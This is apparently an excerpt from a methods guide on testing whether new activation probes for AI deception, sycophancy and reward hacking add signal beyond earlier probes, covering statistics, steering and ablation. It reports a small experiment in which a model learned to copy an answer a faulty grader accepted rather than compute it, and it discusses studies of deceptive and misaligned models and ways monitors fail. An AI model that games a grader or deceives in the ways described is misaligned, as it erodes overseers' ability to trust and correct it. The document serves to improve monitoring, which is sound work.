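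It is more common to measure the performance of φ(X) and the baseline B separately and compute Perf(φ(X)) − Perf(B), which Hewitt and colleagues call baselined probing. Suppose the earlier probes catch 90 of 100 deceptive texts and the new probe catches only the other ten. By this measure the new probe is 80 texts worse than the earlier ones, even though adding it to them catches ten more.

If Perf is the negative of log loss, the conditional difference estimates

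I_V(φ(X) → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, φ(X))

where Y is the label and H_V is the lowest expected log loss that any predictor from a chosen family V can reach. The family has to be part of the definition. Ordinary mutual information places no limit on the predictor, so an encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the readable version. With logistic regression as V, the gain is what the new score adds for someone who combines scores linearly. A more flexible model might extract the same information from the earlier scores alone, so it is worth trying one before crediting the new probe.

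Conditioning on the baseline can change the conclusion. In ELMo, an older language model, baselined probing measured 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information in the first contextual layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing measured 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent decline was in information that the word embedding already supplied. For sentiment, the first layer's conditional value was 0.17 bits, slightly below the baselined value of 0.18. Perfect fitting would rule this out, because a probe that receives both inputs can ignore the baseline. Gains of around 0.01 bits were therefore too small to interpret in that experiment.

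A team can also use the whole activation as φ(X) to estimate how much any linear probe on that activation could add to the earlier scores, although the thousands of extra inputs make overfitting much more likely. If the estimate is close to zero with plenty of data, training another linear probe for that label at that layer is unlikely to help.

### Stating the label and the baseline

Whether a new probe adds signal depends on the label being predicted and the baseline it is added to. Suppose a deception probe and a new sycophancy probe have scores that correlate at 0.75 within each class. Adding the new score to the old one might not improve prediction of the deception label at all, but might raise AUROC for the sycophancy label from 0.76 to 0.93 on the same texts. A claim that the new probe "adds information" is therefore ambiguous unless the label is specified.

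A label's name can also be misleading. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) trains a probe on sycophancy and tests it on lying. Its sycophancy label separates prompts where the user's opinion is wrong from prompts where it is right, and its lying label separates false statements from true ones. The probe reads the last token of the prompt, before the model has replied. A probe that only recognises false claims could therefore do well on both labels.

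*Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* reports a more extreme case. A direction separated a fine-tuned Qwen model from its base version with an AUROC of 1.000. But its score never crossed the threshold in 342 cases where the Qwen model continued an unsafe course of action, so it was useless as an alarm for that behaviour.

The baseline should include easily available information as well as earlier probes. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* compares its probes with a classifier that uses only word frequencies in the text. For the largest model, that classifier had an AUROC of about 0.48 and the probe 1.000. However, the label records whether the system prompt told the model to deceive, so someone who could read the prompt would know the label without any probe. Among responses to factual questions that were labelled deceptive, between 29% and 41% still contained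 the correct answer, and in the two models examined, the probe detected these as well as it detected successful lies.

Sometimes the output alone is enough to detect reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. In a small experiment, a researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic with a faulty grader that accepted both the correct answer and the total obtained by treating every minus sign as a plus. The prompt included this second number as a "previous attempt". After about five training steps, the model had stopped calculating and just copied that number.

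A linear probe distinguished copied answers from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.998 on new prompts. However, checking whether the answer matched the number in the prompt classified every case correctly, so the probe could not improve on that check. The size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. The probe also could not reliably predict copying in advance, since its AUROC was only 0.565 at the last token before the answer.

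When the grader also required several lines of working, the model did the arithmetic instead of learning to disguise the copied answer. The experiment used one tiny model, one task and single training runs, so it is weak evidence about subtler hacks. But it shows why a high AUROC can't establish a probe's value unless someone has measured how much can already be learned from the output.

### Two probes with normal scores

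A case with two probes shows how correlation affects added signal. Suppose both scores are scaled to variance 1 within each class and follow a joint normal distribution with the same correlation ρ in both classes. Let d₁ be the difference between the two classes' average scores on the earlier probe, and d₂ the same difference on the new probe. As *Combining Biomarkers to Improve Diagnostic Accuracy in Detecting Diseases With Group‐Tested Data* points out, the normal distribution is unusual in giving an explicit formula for the best linear combination and its AUROC.

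Within each class, s₂ − ρs₁ is the part of the new score that is uncorrelated with the earlier one. It has variance 1 − ρ², and its averages in the two classes differ by d₂ − ρd₁. For uncorrelated normal scores, the squared separations add up, so the squared separation of the best combination is

D² = d₁² + (d₂ − ρd₁)²/(1 − ρ²)

The second term is the gain, and the combined AUROC is Φ(D/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

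The table uses d₁ = 2 and d₂ = 1.5. Used alone, the earlier probe has an AUROC of 0.92 and the new probe has an AUROC of 0.86. The log loss assumes that half the texts are positive.

| Within-class correlation | Squared separation gained | AUROC with both | Detection at 1% false alarms | Log loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier probe only | – | 0.92 | 37% | 0.51 |
| 0 | 2.25 | 0.96 | 57% | 0.36 |
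| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 45% | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.92 | 37% | 0.51 |
| 0.95 | 1.64 | 0.95 | 52% | 0.40 |

At a correlation of 0.75, the new probe's correlation with the earlier probe fully accounts for its separation of 1.5 (0.75 × the earlier probe's separation of 2), so it adds nothing to the earlier probe even though it is a good detector on its own. At a correlation of 0.3, the correlation accounts for a separation of only 0.6, and the other 0.9 is new.

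At a correlation of 0.95, the new probe separates the classes by 1.5, less than the 1.9 expected from the correlation. The two scores share most of their noise, but the earlier score has more signal. The best combination subtracts about 0.7 times the new score from the earlier one, which cancels much more noise than signal. The new probe therefore gets a negative weight, even though its score rises with the behaviour.

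This kind of gain can easily disappear on other texts. If the team kept those weights and the correlation fell from 0.95 to 0.75, AUROC would drop to 0.85, below the 0.92 of the earlier probe alone. A large negative weight on a probe that works by itself is therefore a reason to examine the gain before relying on it.

Rules of thumb based on correlation miss such cases. *Identification of Urine Biomarkers to Improve Eligibility for Prostate Biopsy* claims that combining variables helps only if they are uncorrelated, and considers only pairs of markers with correlations of up to 0.3. *Optimizing the diagnostic power with gastric emptying scintigraphy at multiple time points* uses simulations to derive a milder rule, that the benefit fades as correlations reach 0.7 and above. This rule fits the table fairly well up to a correlation of 0.75, but does not fit the last row.

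*Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models* finds the opposite trend. For two predictors that both raised the risk, AUROC rose from 0.64 at a correlation of −0.2 to 0.68 at 0.4. The trends differ because the simulation kept each predictor's coefficient in the joint model constant, whereas the table keeps each probe's own separation constant. If both coefficients are positive and fixed, a higher correlation makes the two scores rise together more often, which spreads the combined score further. The table is closer to a team's situation because a team measures its probes' separate AUROCs first.

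The formula also assumes that both classes have the same covariance. If they don't, the combination with the highest AUROC may not be the best at low false-alarm rates. For this reason, *Biomarker selection for medical diagnosis* optimises a partial AUROC, which covers only a chosen range of false-alarm rates. A team that plans to run at 1% false alarms should at least choose between models A and B by their performance at that rate.

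### The remainder's own AUROC

A quicker but unreliable test is to orthogonalise the new direction against the earlier ones and compute the AUROC of the remainder's score on held-out texts. The remainder can detect the behaviour even when the new probe adds no signal, and it can fail to detect the behaviour when the probe does add signal. In the earlier example with three entries, the remainder had an AUROC of 0.45 but contained all the added signal. Two versions of the current example show both kinds of error.

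| Cosine similarity of the directions | Within-class correlation of the scores | AUROC of the remainder | AUROC of the earlier probe | AUROC with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

In the first row, the directions are perpendicular, so the remainder is the whole new direction. Its AUROC is high because it detects the same thing as the earlier probe, but it is redundant because the two probes' errors are correlated to exactly the degree that makes it so. In the second row, subtraction removes 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, which is all of the new score's separation, and leaves only noise. This noise is correlated with the earlier probe's noise, so model B can use it to cancel some of the earlier probe's noise.

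Shah and colleagues retrained 55 harmfulness probes after removing the original directions. The mean AUROC of 0.96 shows that the new probes work, but as with the first row, it doesn't show that they would improve on the old ones.

Under the formula's assumptions, the test becomes reliable if the team subtracts ρ times the earlier score from the new one, where ρ is the correlation within each class. The squared separation of the remainder then equals the gain exactly. For the four correlations in the first table, the remainder's AUROCs are 0.86, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.18. An AUROC of 0.18 indicates as much signal as 0.82, because a fitted model can reverse the sign.

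*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* checks its probes against entropy, the spread of the model's predicted probabilities over possible next tokens, to rule out a simpler explanation for their performance. Lying might make a model less certain of its next word, so a "deception" probe could be measuring entropy. The paper estimates entropy at the probe's layer, removes the variation correlated with it, and measures AUROC again on the remainder. If the probes were detecting entropy, their correlation with it should have been above 0.8 and their AUROC should have fallen by more than 0.10.

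Neither happened in any of the 12 combinations of four Gemma 3 models and three datasets. The largest correlation was 0.454 in absolute value, and its sign varied between models and datasets. AUROC fell by at most 0.0038. The paper concludes that the probes are not entropy detectors.

The conclusion is sound, but the comparison was not demanding, because entropy alone was a weak predictor. Its class averages differed by at most 0.98 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76 for normally distributed values. Entropy therefore could not have accounted for the performance of a probe with an AUROC above 0.99.

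The changes also look smaller than they are because AUROC was so close to 1. The largest fall was from 0.9990 to 0.9952, which means the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 0.10% to 0.48%. With 200 honest and 200 deceptive test responses, that is a rise from about 40 to about 190 of the 40,000 pairs. Entropy may have contributed a little to the ranking in that case. The change may also be sampling error, since the bootstrap interval for this model's probe on the same data was about as wide as the change.

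### Many probes for one family of behaviours

Redundancy is worst when a team trains many probes for related behaviours. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained one probe for each of 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, forgery and white lies, plus seven controls for behaviours such as joking. All the probes used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Each training text appeared under both an honest and a deceptive instruction, and only the wording of the instructions differed between types.

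Natarajan and colleagues then correlated the probes' scores on ten deception datasets and grouped the probes by similarity, which gave five clusters. Probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies formed one cluster, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.97. The control probes formed another, and the counterfeit probe was alone. They infer that the different instructions give access to fewer underlying directions than there are instructions.

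These correlations don't determine how many of the probes a monitor needs. If two probes have a within-class correlation of 0.97 and both have an AUROC of 0.70, combining them still gives 0.70. If their AUROCs are instead 0.74 and 0.66, the best combination reaches 0.85 by cancelling their shared noise. The published correlations also pool all the evaluation texts, so if one dataset's style raises both scores, the correlation increases even when the probes make different mistakes within each dataset.

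Natarajan and colleagues' results for individual probes are more informative about prediction. The standard deception probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689 across the ten datasets, and a single probe chosen on separate validation texts reached 0.721. Choosing the best deception-type probe for each dataset gave 0.797, but they call this choice an oracle because it used the evaluation data.

Part of the oracle's advantage comes from luck. If 16 probes had equal true AUROCs and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best would appear about 0.05 better than the average. Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of each dataset, and it ranked first again on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% by chance, so some of the specialisation is real.

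The largest improvement was on questions from a dataset that pressures models to lie about facts they know, where AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697. The standard probe tended to score honest responses there as more deceptive than dishonest ones. Reversing its scores would have given an AUROC of 0.626, so the new probe's gain over the information already in those scores was only about 0.07. A deployed monitor could reverse the scores only if it had a way to detect this kind of text.

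Natarajan and colleagues also tested the probes on a dataset they generated for each type of deception. The matching probe beat the standard one on 12 of the 16 datasets. It ranked in the top three on eight, and would have done so on about three by chance. But many other probes also did well on several datasets. They recommend probes matched to a particular threat and leave ensembles of probes to future work. Fitting models A and B to the 16 scores would show which probes an ensemble could omit.

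*Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* divides misaligned behaviour into 18 indicators and trains linear probes to detect them. Across five behaviours, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.935 on benchmarks unlike the training data, about as good as a strong language model judging the transcripts. This result supports the set of indicators as a whole but doesn't show what each one adds. To find that out, a team would leave one out, refit the combination and measure how much performance drops. If two indicators are near-duplicates, leaving out either alone will barely change performance, so the team should remove indicators one after another, refitting each time.

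Equal performance also does not show whether the probes add anything to the language-model judge. If both have an AUROC of 0.935 and the assumptions of the two-score formula hold, combining them gives an AUROC of 0.94 when the within-class correlation between their scores is 0.9, 0.96 when it is 0.5, and 0.98 when it is zero.

### Safeguards against false gains

When the team splits its data into training and test sets, all replies to one question should go in the same set, as should all paraphrases of one prompt and all turns of one conversation. Bajwa and Poesio's other deception test set, for example, contains 371 role-play scenarios, each with an honest and a deceptive reply. If a team randomly assigned 80% of these replies to training and 20% to testing, about four in five test replies would have their partner in the training data. The new probe could then score better on those replies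 because it was trained on the same scenarios.

The models that combine the scores also need scores from texts that the probes were not trained on. On its own training texts, the new probe would look far better than it is, and model B would learn to trust its score too much. Nested cross-validation avoids this while still using every text:

```
split the texts into outer folds, keeping each group together
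for each outer fold:
    train = all groups outside this fold
    split train into inner folds, keeping each group together
    for each inner fold:
        fit the new probe on the rest of train
        use it to score the inner fold
    fit model A to the earlier probes' scores in train
    fit model B to the earlier and the new scores in train
    refit the new probe on all of train
    score the outer fold and record the predictions of A and B
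compare A and B on the recorded predictions
```

The earlier probes can stay fixed if none of these texts were in their training data. If the team chooses a layer, penalty or pooling method for the new probe, it has to use only `train` to do so. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, for example, selects the penalty from four values by cross-validation within the training set.

A positive gain can be due to chance, so the team computes a confidence interval with a paired bootstrap. It draws groups at random with replacement, keeping the original number of groups, and computes the gain of B over A on that sample. It repeats this about 1,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the gains as the interval. Both models are scored on the same texts in each sample, so errors they share cancel out. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.02 and the two errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard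 error of the difference is about 0.009, compared with 0.028 if the errors are treated as independent.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) computes its intervals by resampling whole groups: it draws questions and keeps all the rows that belong to each. Drawing rows individually would treat several answers to one question as independent evidence and usually make the interval too narrow. The bootstrap leaves the fitted probes unchanged, so it doesn't measure how much the gain would vary with new training texts. Repeating the whole procedure with different splits gives some idea of that variation.

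A shuffled-label control helps to explain a gain. The team shuffles the labels across the whole dataset and repeats every step. The average gain should then be zero or slightly negative, and a clearly positive value suggests leakage between training and test texts. In the arithmetic experiment, a probe trained on shuffled labels had an AUROC of 0.54, close to chance.

A random-direction control keeps the true labels for models A and B but replaces the new probe with a random direction. A random direction may produce a real gain if the label's information is spread over many directions, so the new probe should clearly beat the random ones. As with cosine similarities, probes trained on shuffled labels give more realistic random directions than sampling uniformly from the whole space.

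Testing many probes requires a further correction. If the team runs independent tests at the 5% level on 20 probes that add nothing, there is a 64% chance that at least one appears to help. Dividing the level by the number of tests, so that each probe has to pass at 0.25%, controls this risk but can be too strict when the probes are highly correlated. Alternatively, the team can repeat the search with many sets of realistic random directions, record the largest gain from each set, and require the best real probe to exceed nearly all of these maxima. The correction has to account for every layer, penalty and instruction the team tried. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes in their first experiment alone, so reporting only the best one would have been badly misleading. If there is enough data, the simplest solution is to choose the probe on one set of groups and measure its gain once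 on another.

To show that a probe is *redundant*, a team should decide beforehand which gain would be too small to matter, then check that the whole confidence interval for the gain lies below it. A statistically insignificant gain isn't enough, because it may only mean that there were too few texts. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* uses a margin of ±0.05 in AUROC to judge whether further training had left a probe's performance unchanged. That margin would be too wide for a new monitor, because in the two-score example a gain of only 0.03 in AUROC raised detection at 1% false alarms from 37% to 52%.

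## What intervention shows about separate directions

A new probe can improve prediction even if the model doesn't use the probe's direction. Researchers have to change the activations and observe the effect to find out whether later layers use that direction, and whether they treat it separately from the directions of the earlier probes.

### Steering, ablation and controls

In the basic experiment, the team steers or ablates one direction at one layer. It then measures how strongly later activations express the other direction, by dot product or cosine similarity, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Finally, it swaps the directions and repeats the experiment.

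*Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which tests a direction for the language in which a model replies, uses these formulas:

steering: h′ = h + αΔd
ablation: h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d)d

Here h is the activation, d is the unit-length direction, μ is the average activation, Δ is the average difference between the two languages along d, and α is a multiplier between 0 and 30. At α = 1, steering moves the activation by the average difference between the languages, and at α = 30 by 30 times that. Ablation here replaces the component along d with its average instead of zero. If the component is about 9 in one language and 11 in the other, setting it to zero moves every activation by about ten units, to a value that never occurs naturally, whereas setting it to 10 moves each by only about one.

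Any large change can disrupt a model, so the experiment needs a comparison with random directions. *Steering the Language Axis* scales its random vectors to the same length as the steering vector. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) steers models along a direction for correct answers. It compares this with both a random direction and one perpendicular to the learned direction. In Qwen2-7B, the random direction shifted the outcome by −0.8 percentage points and the perpendicular one by −0.3. If the paper's p-values of 0.81 and 0.92 come from ordinary two-sided tests, both standard errors are about three points, so effects of several points remain possible.

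Ablation requires a different kind of control, such as ablating random directions. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, ablated difference-in-means directions for 17 concepts in 29 base models, which have had no chat training. Henry then measured separation at the final layer, which is the distance between the average activations with and without the concept, divided by the scatter around them. Ablating the concept direction reduced separation by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. In each of the 472 combinations of concept and model analysed, ablating the concept direction reduced separation more than ablating any of ten random directions. However, the analysis left out 21 combinations, mostly those in which ablation had failed to reduce separation, so the success rate over all 493 was about 96%.

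The 0.07% mainly reflects the number of dimensions, d, because a random direction's squared cosine similarity with a fixed one averages 1/d, or between 0.02% and 0.2% for these models. Henry therefore doesn't treat the ratio between the two reductions as an effect size, since doubling a model's width roughly doubles it. The control rules out the possibility that ablating any direction would have the same effect, but ablating any high-variance direction still might. Directions fitted to shuffled labels would again be a stricter control. In an informal experiment on GPT-2, steering along random directions drawn with the covariance of real activations had much more effect than steering along uniformly random ones.

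Henry measured separation rather than behaviour, and reduced separation doesn't always mean lost information. In Gemma 2 2B, the ablation removed almost none of the information a probe could decode.

### When perpendicular directions affect each other

If r and v are perpendicular directions of length one, ablating v leaves the score along r unchanged at that layer:

r·(x − (v·x)v) = r·x

This guarantee doesn't extend to later layers. Suppose the activation is (2, 1) and the next layer adds half of the first entry to the second, giving (2, 2). If the team ablates the first entry before that layer, the second stays at 1 rather than rising to 2. If it ablates the second entry instead, the first stays at 2. The first direction affects the second even though they are perpendicular, and the team would miss this if it ablated only the second.

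In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) studied two perpendicular directions that influence whether a model refuses a request. Ablating either one reduced the expression of the other in later layers. The first direction was a difference in means, and they found the second by optimising its effect on refusal while keeping it perpendicular to the first. They measured expression as the cosine similarity between each direction and the last token's activation through the layers of Gemma 2 2B, on 128 prompts.

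They therefore propose a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every layer l in the set,

cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, λ) = cos(x⁽ˡ⁾ with μ ablated, λ)
cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, μ) = cos(x⁽ˡ⁾ with λ ablated, μ)

The ablated activation at each layer comes from a run with the ablation also applied at earlier layers, so the comparison includes indirect effects. The definition is relative to the activations and layers tested, and it covers ablation but not steering.

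Real models don't satisfy these equations exactly. Wollschläger and colleagues penalised squared changes in cosine similarity to search for directions that came close. They found several that barely affected one another's expression but still influenced refusal, although the later ones had weaker effects. So directions with nearly independent effects exist, but making two directions perpendicular is not enough to find them.

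Cosine similarity also depends on the length of the activation. If an activation of length 1 has a component of 0.6 along μ, ablating μ shortens it to 0.8 and raises its cosine similarity with every perpendicular direction by 25%, even if later layers do nothing. This increase can't explain the reductions that Wollschläger and colleagues observed, but it could hide smaller ones, so a team should compare dot products as well.

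### More than 800 directions for writing code

Two perpendicular directions can also have the same effect on behaviour. In *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (2024), Jacob G-W started with a vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat reply in Python when added to its activations at layer 8. Jacob G-W then trained a second vector, perpendicular to the first, to produce the same activations at layer 16. Repeating this, with each new vector perpendicular to all the previous ones, gave 1,558 vectors in a 2,048-dimensional space. Most of the first 800 or so made the model write code.

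Jacob G-W considers two explanations. The first is that a model may represent a common feature redundantly, along many directions, and use whichever interferes least with everything else it has to represent. If so, more common features should have more vectors. The first results seemed to fit this prediction, but a closer look also found roughly 800 vectors for two rarer behaviours, replying as an alien species and posing a science problem. Jacob G-W also doubts that a model would need 800 representations of coding.

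The second explanation is that the vectors are adversarial, meaning they push the activations to unnatural values that happen to trigger the behaviour. The new vectors had lengths of about 20, compared with 7 for the original, and stopped working when shortened to 7. But nothing in the training favoured short vectors, and the effects carried over to other prompts. Jacob G-W leaves the question open, but suggests checking whether the activations have large components along these vectors when the model writes code without steering.

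Readers discussing the post proposed that all the vectors share a small component along one direction, g, that the model uses. This is possible because the squared cosine similarities between g and a set of perpendicular directions can add up to at most 1, so 800 perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine similarity of 0.035 with g. At length 20, each would move the activation 0.7 units along g. The original vector would move it equally far at length 7 if its cosine similarity with g were 0.1.

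However, the average of 20 such vectors would also move the activation 0.7 units along g. The average of the first 20 didn't produce code until Jacob G-W scaled it back up, so a shared direction with a purely linear effect can't be the whole explanation.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more general problem, which is that infinitely many vectors can steer a model equally well. This happens if changes along some direction have no effect on the output, because adding any multiple of that direction to a steering vector then makes no difference. For example, if later layers use only the sum of two entries, then (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2) all have the same effect, even though the first two are perpendicular. In the paper's experiments on five traits and two model families, adding perpendicular components to a steering vector did not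 detectably change the model's behaviour.

So a new direction that steers the model the same way as an old one is not evidence of a second mechanism, even if the two are perpendicular. The case for a second mechanism is especially weak if an optimiser chose the new direction for that effect, as in the code experiment. Directions fitted only to labels avoid this selection, but they can still converge in later layers.

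### Misalignment vectors that partly converge

Fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Researchers compared two vectors that each produce this effect in Qwen2.5-14B. One was the difference in means between misaligned and aligned responses. The other came from a minimal form of fine-tuning that learns a single vector and adds varying multiples of it to the activations.

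At the same layer, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.04, compared with about 0.014 for two random directions in a model of this width. But the changes they caused in later activations had a cosine similarity of 0.42, significantly higher than for random vectors. Their effects partly converged but still differed greatly.

The researchers found some evidence that the two vectors share a relevant component hidden by noise. The vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.04, so removing the difference-in-means direction from the learned vector takes away only about 0.2% of its squared length. This removal reduced misaligned responses by 30%. The shared component therefore had a far larger effect than its length would suggest, but most of the learned vector's effect remained without it. The researchers think nonlinear processing may also map the two vectors onto similar directions in later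 layers.

Directions that are nearly parallel can still have different effects. The same researchers computed separate misalignment directions from responses about gender, medicine and finance. These had cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.95 with the general misalignment direction, so orthogonalising them against it would leave retained shares of 0.58 to 0.10. Steering with the gender direction made all of the model's misaligned responses sexist, which the general direction did not do. The researchers point out that such a direction may just combine general misalignment with a topic. Steering with the remainder after orthogonalising would help to test this. If the remainder only made the model talk about gender, there would be no reason to call it a separate kind of misalignment.

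### Testing what remains after subtraction

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) runs this kind of test on a different behaviour. The study adds a vector for a concept, such as bread, to the activations of Gemma 3 27B and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. Of 500 concepts, 242 had detection rates of at least 32%. The difference between the average vectors of the detected and undetected concepts gives one direction. The study then splits each concept vector into its projection onto this direction and the remainder.

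If this direction alone determined detection, swapping the projections of detected and undetected concepts would reverse their detection rates, and swapping the remainders would have no effect. The study repeated the swaps with a direction from penalised regression.

| Direction | Concepts | No swap | Projections swapped | Remainders swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
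| Difference in means | Undetected | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |
| Penalised regression | Detected | 65.3% | 49.6% | 31.6% |
| Penalised regression | Undetected | 9.2% | 17.9% | 36.0% |

Both parts affect detection. Their effects are about equal when the direction is the difference in means, but the remainder has the larger effect when the direction comes from regression. The remainder's effect, like its length, therefore depends on how the direction was fitted.

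The study then subtracted the difference-in-means direction from the vectors of the detected concepts and computed three principal components of what remained. Judging by the associated words and the model's responses, the components run roughly from casual to formal, from concrete to abstract, and from emotions to careers. Steering along each component triggered detection, and detection rates rose with steering strength differently for each.

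Both positive and negative multiples of these components made the model report an injected thought, which is evidence against a single linear score with a threshold. The model never reported an injected thought when there was none, so its score without steering must be below the threshold. If adding a vector raised the score above the threshold, subtracting the same vector would move the score further below it, so only one sign could produce a report.

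The effects of the three components are only partly separate. In the layers just after the injection, different concept vectors activate different features. These features then suppress a common set of "gate" features that make the answer "No" more likely. Restoring the most important gates to their unsteered values reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Directions can be separate at one layer and feed into the same computation a few layers later, so a claim that two directions are separate should specify the layers. This mechanism also responds to disturbances in many directions, so researchers should compare a component with random vectors of the same length before assigning it a meaning of its own.

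### Accurate probes that fail to steer

The opposite can also happen, as with the unpenalised probes in *Pretty Linear Liars*, which predict well but fail to steer. These are regression probes, which predict a number instead of a yes-or-no label. Along each principal component of the activations, such a probe's weight is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the component's covariance with the target in the training data, σ² is its variance, λ is the strength of the penalty on the weights and n is the number of texts. Without a penalty, the weight is the covariance divided by the variance.

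Because of sampling error, even a component unrelated to the target has a covariance with it of about σσ_f/√n, where σ_f is the target's standard deviation. Dividing by the component's variance, σ², gives a weight of about σ_f/(σ√n), which grows as that variance shrinks. The following table shows these weights for 8,000 texts and a target with a standard deviation of 1.

| Component | Standard deviation | Covariance with target | Weight, no penalty | Weight, λ = 10,000 |
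|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used by the model | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Unrelated, high variance | 1 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| Unrelated, low variance | 0.01 | 0.00011 | 1.1 | 0.00009 |

Without a penalty, the low-variance component gets the largest weight. It hardly affects the prediction, because it contributes only 1.1 × 0.01 = 0.011 to the typical variation in the score, compared with 0.3 for the component the model uses. But steering moves the activation along each component in proportion to its weight, regardless of its variance. The probe direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.26 with the component the model uses, and 100 such low-variance components would reduce this to 0.03. Steering along the probe direction would therefore move the activation almost entirely in ways the model ignores.

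*Pretty Linear Liars* tests this in Llama-2-7B with probes for people's birth years. The experiment takes the component along a probe's direction from the activation for, for example, someone born in the 1980s and inserts it into the activation for someone born in the 1920s. If the model uses the direction, its predicted birth decade should move towards the 1980s. With the unpenalised probe, the mean squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The best penalised probe reduced it to 7.1, and a direction trained on the results of such swaps reduced it to 6.4. The penalised probe's direction was 26° from this trained direction, compared with 85° for the unpenalised probe's.

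A held-out test would have shown that the unpenalised probe was overfitted in this case. When the experimenters fitted it to 80% of the data, its error was 0.05 on those people and 0.38 on the rest, while the penalised probe's errors were 0.27 and 0.28. However, good held-out prediction doesn't guarantee that a direction affects the output. In a small transformer trained on sequences from a known random process, the unpenalised probe predicted held-out data about ten times better than the penalised one, but steering with it had almost no effect.

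The evidence covers one language model and one small transformer. The theory applies to continuous targets, whereas most safety probes use logistic regression. The recommended penalty is the one that gives the best intervention results, because too strong a penalty made the interventions less accurate again.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) finds that, for steering vectors built by contrasting prompts, simple measures of how well two classes separate strongly predict how well the vectors steer, across several model families and datasets. These are correlations, and the paper says it remains unclear whether the models use the separation.

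Interventions can also give false positives. *Parasite Features* (2026) distinguishes directions that discriminate between inputs from directions that steer outputs, and a direction can do one without the other. Suppose the first entry of an activation is 1 for deceptive texts and −1 for honest ones but does not affect later layers, while the second entry is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. Swapping the component along (0.71, 0.71) from a deceptive text into an honest one changes the honest activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output changes as if the model used this direction to represent deception, but only because the swap turned a difference in the first entry into a change in the second. Swapping each entry separately would reveal the problem, because neither swap would change the output.

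*Parasite Features* gives two conditions that together should generally be enough for a discriminating and a steering direction to operate independently. The first is that the concepts are unrelated in the training data, like a subject's gender and a verb's number. The second is that moving along the discriminating direction doesn't change how the model responds to the steering direction. Deception and sycophancy are unlikely to meet the first condition. Their directions could still operate independently, since the conditions aren't necessary, but a team would have to show this by experiment.

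### Whether a monitor needs a causal direction

A monitor only has to detect a behaviour, so its direction doesn't need to affect that behaviour. Suppose a model settles on a deceptive answer at layer 10, and this leaves a trace at layer 20 that no later layer uses. Ablating the trace wouldn't change the model's output, but a probe that reads it could still detect deception reliably. If adding the probe's score to those of the earlier probes improves held-out prediction, that is a good reason to include it. Conversely, a direction that steers the model would be useless as a monitor if activations along it never varied between real texts.

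The team needs to intervene on the model to support stronger claims, such as that the model represents evaluation awareness separately from deception, or that suppressing a direction will stop a behaviour. To support the first claim, the team can steer along each direction and measure both behaviours, as well as how strongly each direction is expressed in later layers. If steering along each direction mainly changes its own behaviour, and steering by the same amount along random directions changes neither, that is good evidence that the two directions have separate effects.

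A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one. The steering may have been too weak or applied at the wrong layer, or later layers may have rebuilt what an ablation removed. Henry compared ablations at several depths for 42 combinations of concept and model, and in 40 of them the deepest single site reduced final-layer separation the most. This is consistent with rebuilding, because a deeper ablation leaves fewer layers to rebuild what was removed. The six self-related states discussed earlier may therefore be separate even though steering controlled only one or two of them in each model.

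Whether the model uses a direction may still matter to a team that relies on a monitor for a long time. If a direction has no effect on the output, further training puts no direct pressure on the model to keep it, so it could shift or disappear while the behaviour stays the same. A direction that the model uses might last longer, although training can also move a behaviour to other directions. The team can check for both kinds of change by retesting the probe after each round of training.

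## Whether the added signal survives on new data

A team usually measures added signal on held-out texts from the same dataset as its training texts. The two sets share a source, a prompt template and a way of producing the behaviour, so anything that correlates with the label in the training texts also correlates with it in the held-out texts. If every text labelled "aware of being tested" is a multiple-choice question, a probe that detects multiple-choice questions will improve held-out prediction as much as a probe for evaluation awareness would. That gain may disappear on texts in another format.

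### Freezing the probes and the combining rule

To test how far a gain extends, the team freezes everything it has fitted and scores datasets it has not used. The frozen parts are the basis of earlier directions, the new direction and its sign, the layer, the pooling over tokens, the weights of models A and B, and the alarm threshold. The new datasets should differ in source, topic, template and what causes the behaviour. For instance, a team that trained on instructed lies should test on lies that a model told under pressure or because of fine-tuning.

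Refitting the combining rule on the new data can hide a failure. In the earlier example, the two probes' scores were normal and uncorrelated, and in training they separated the classes by 2 standard deviations for the earlier probe and 1.5 for the new one. Suppose the earlier probe alone still has an AUROC of 0.92 on the new data, but the new probe's separation changes.

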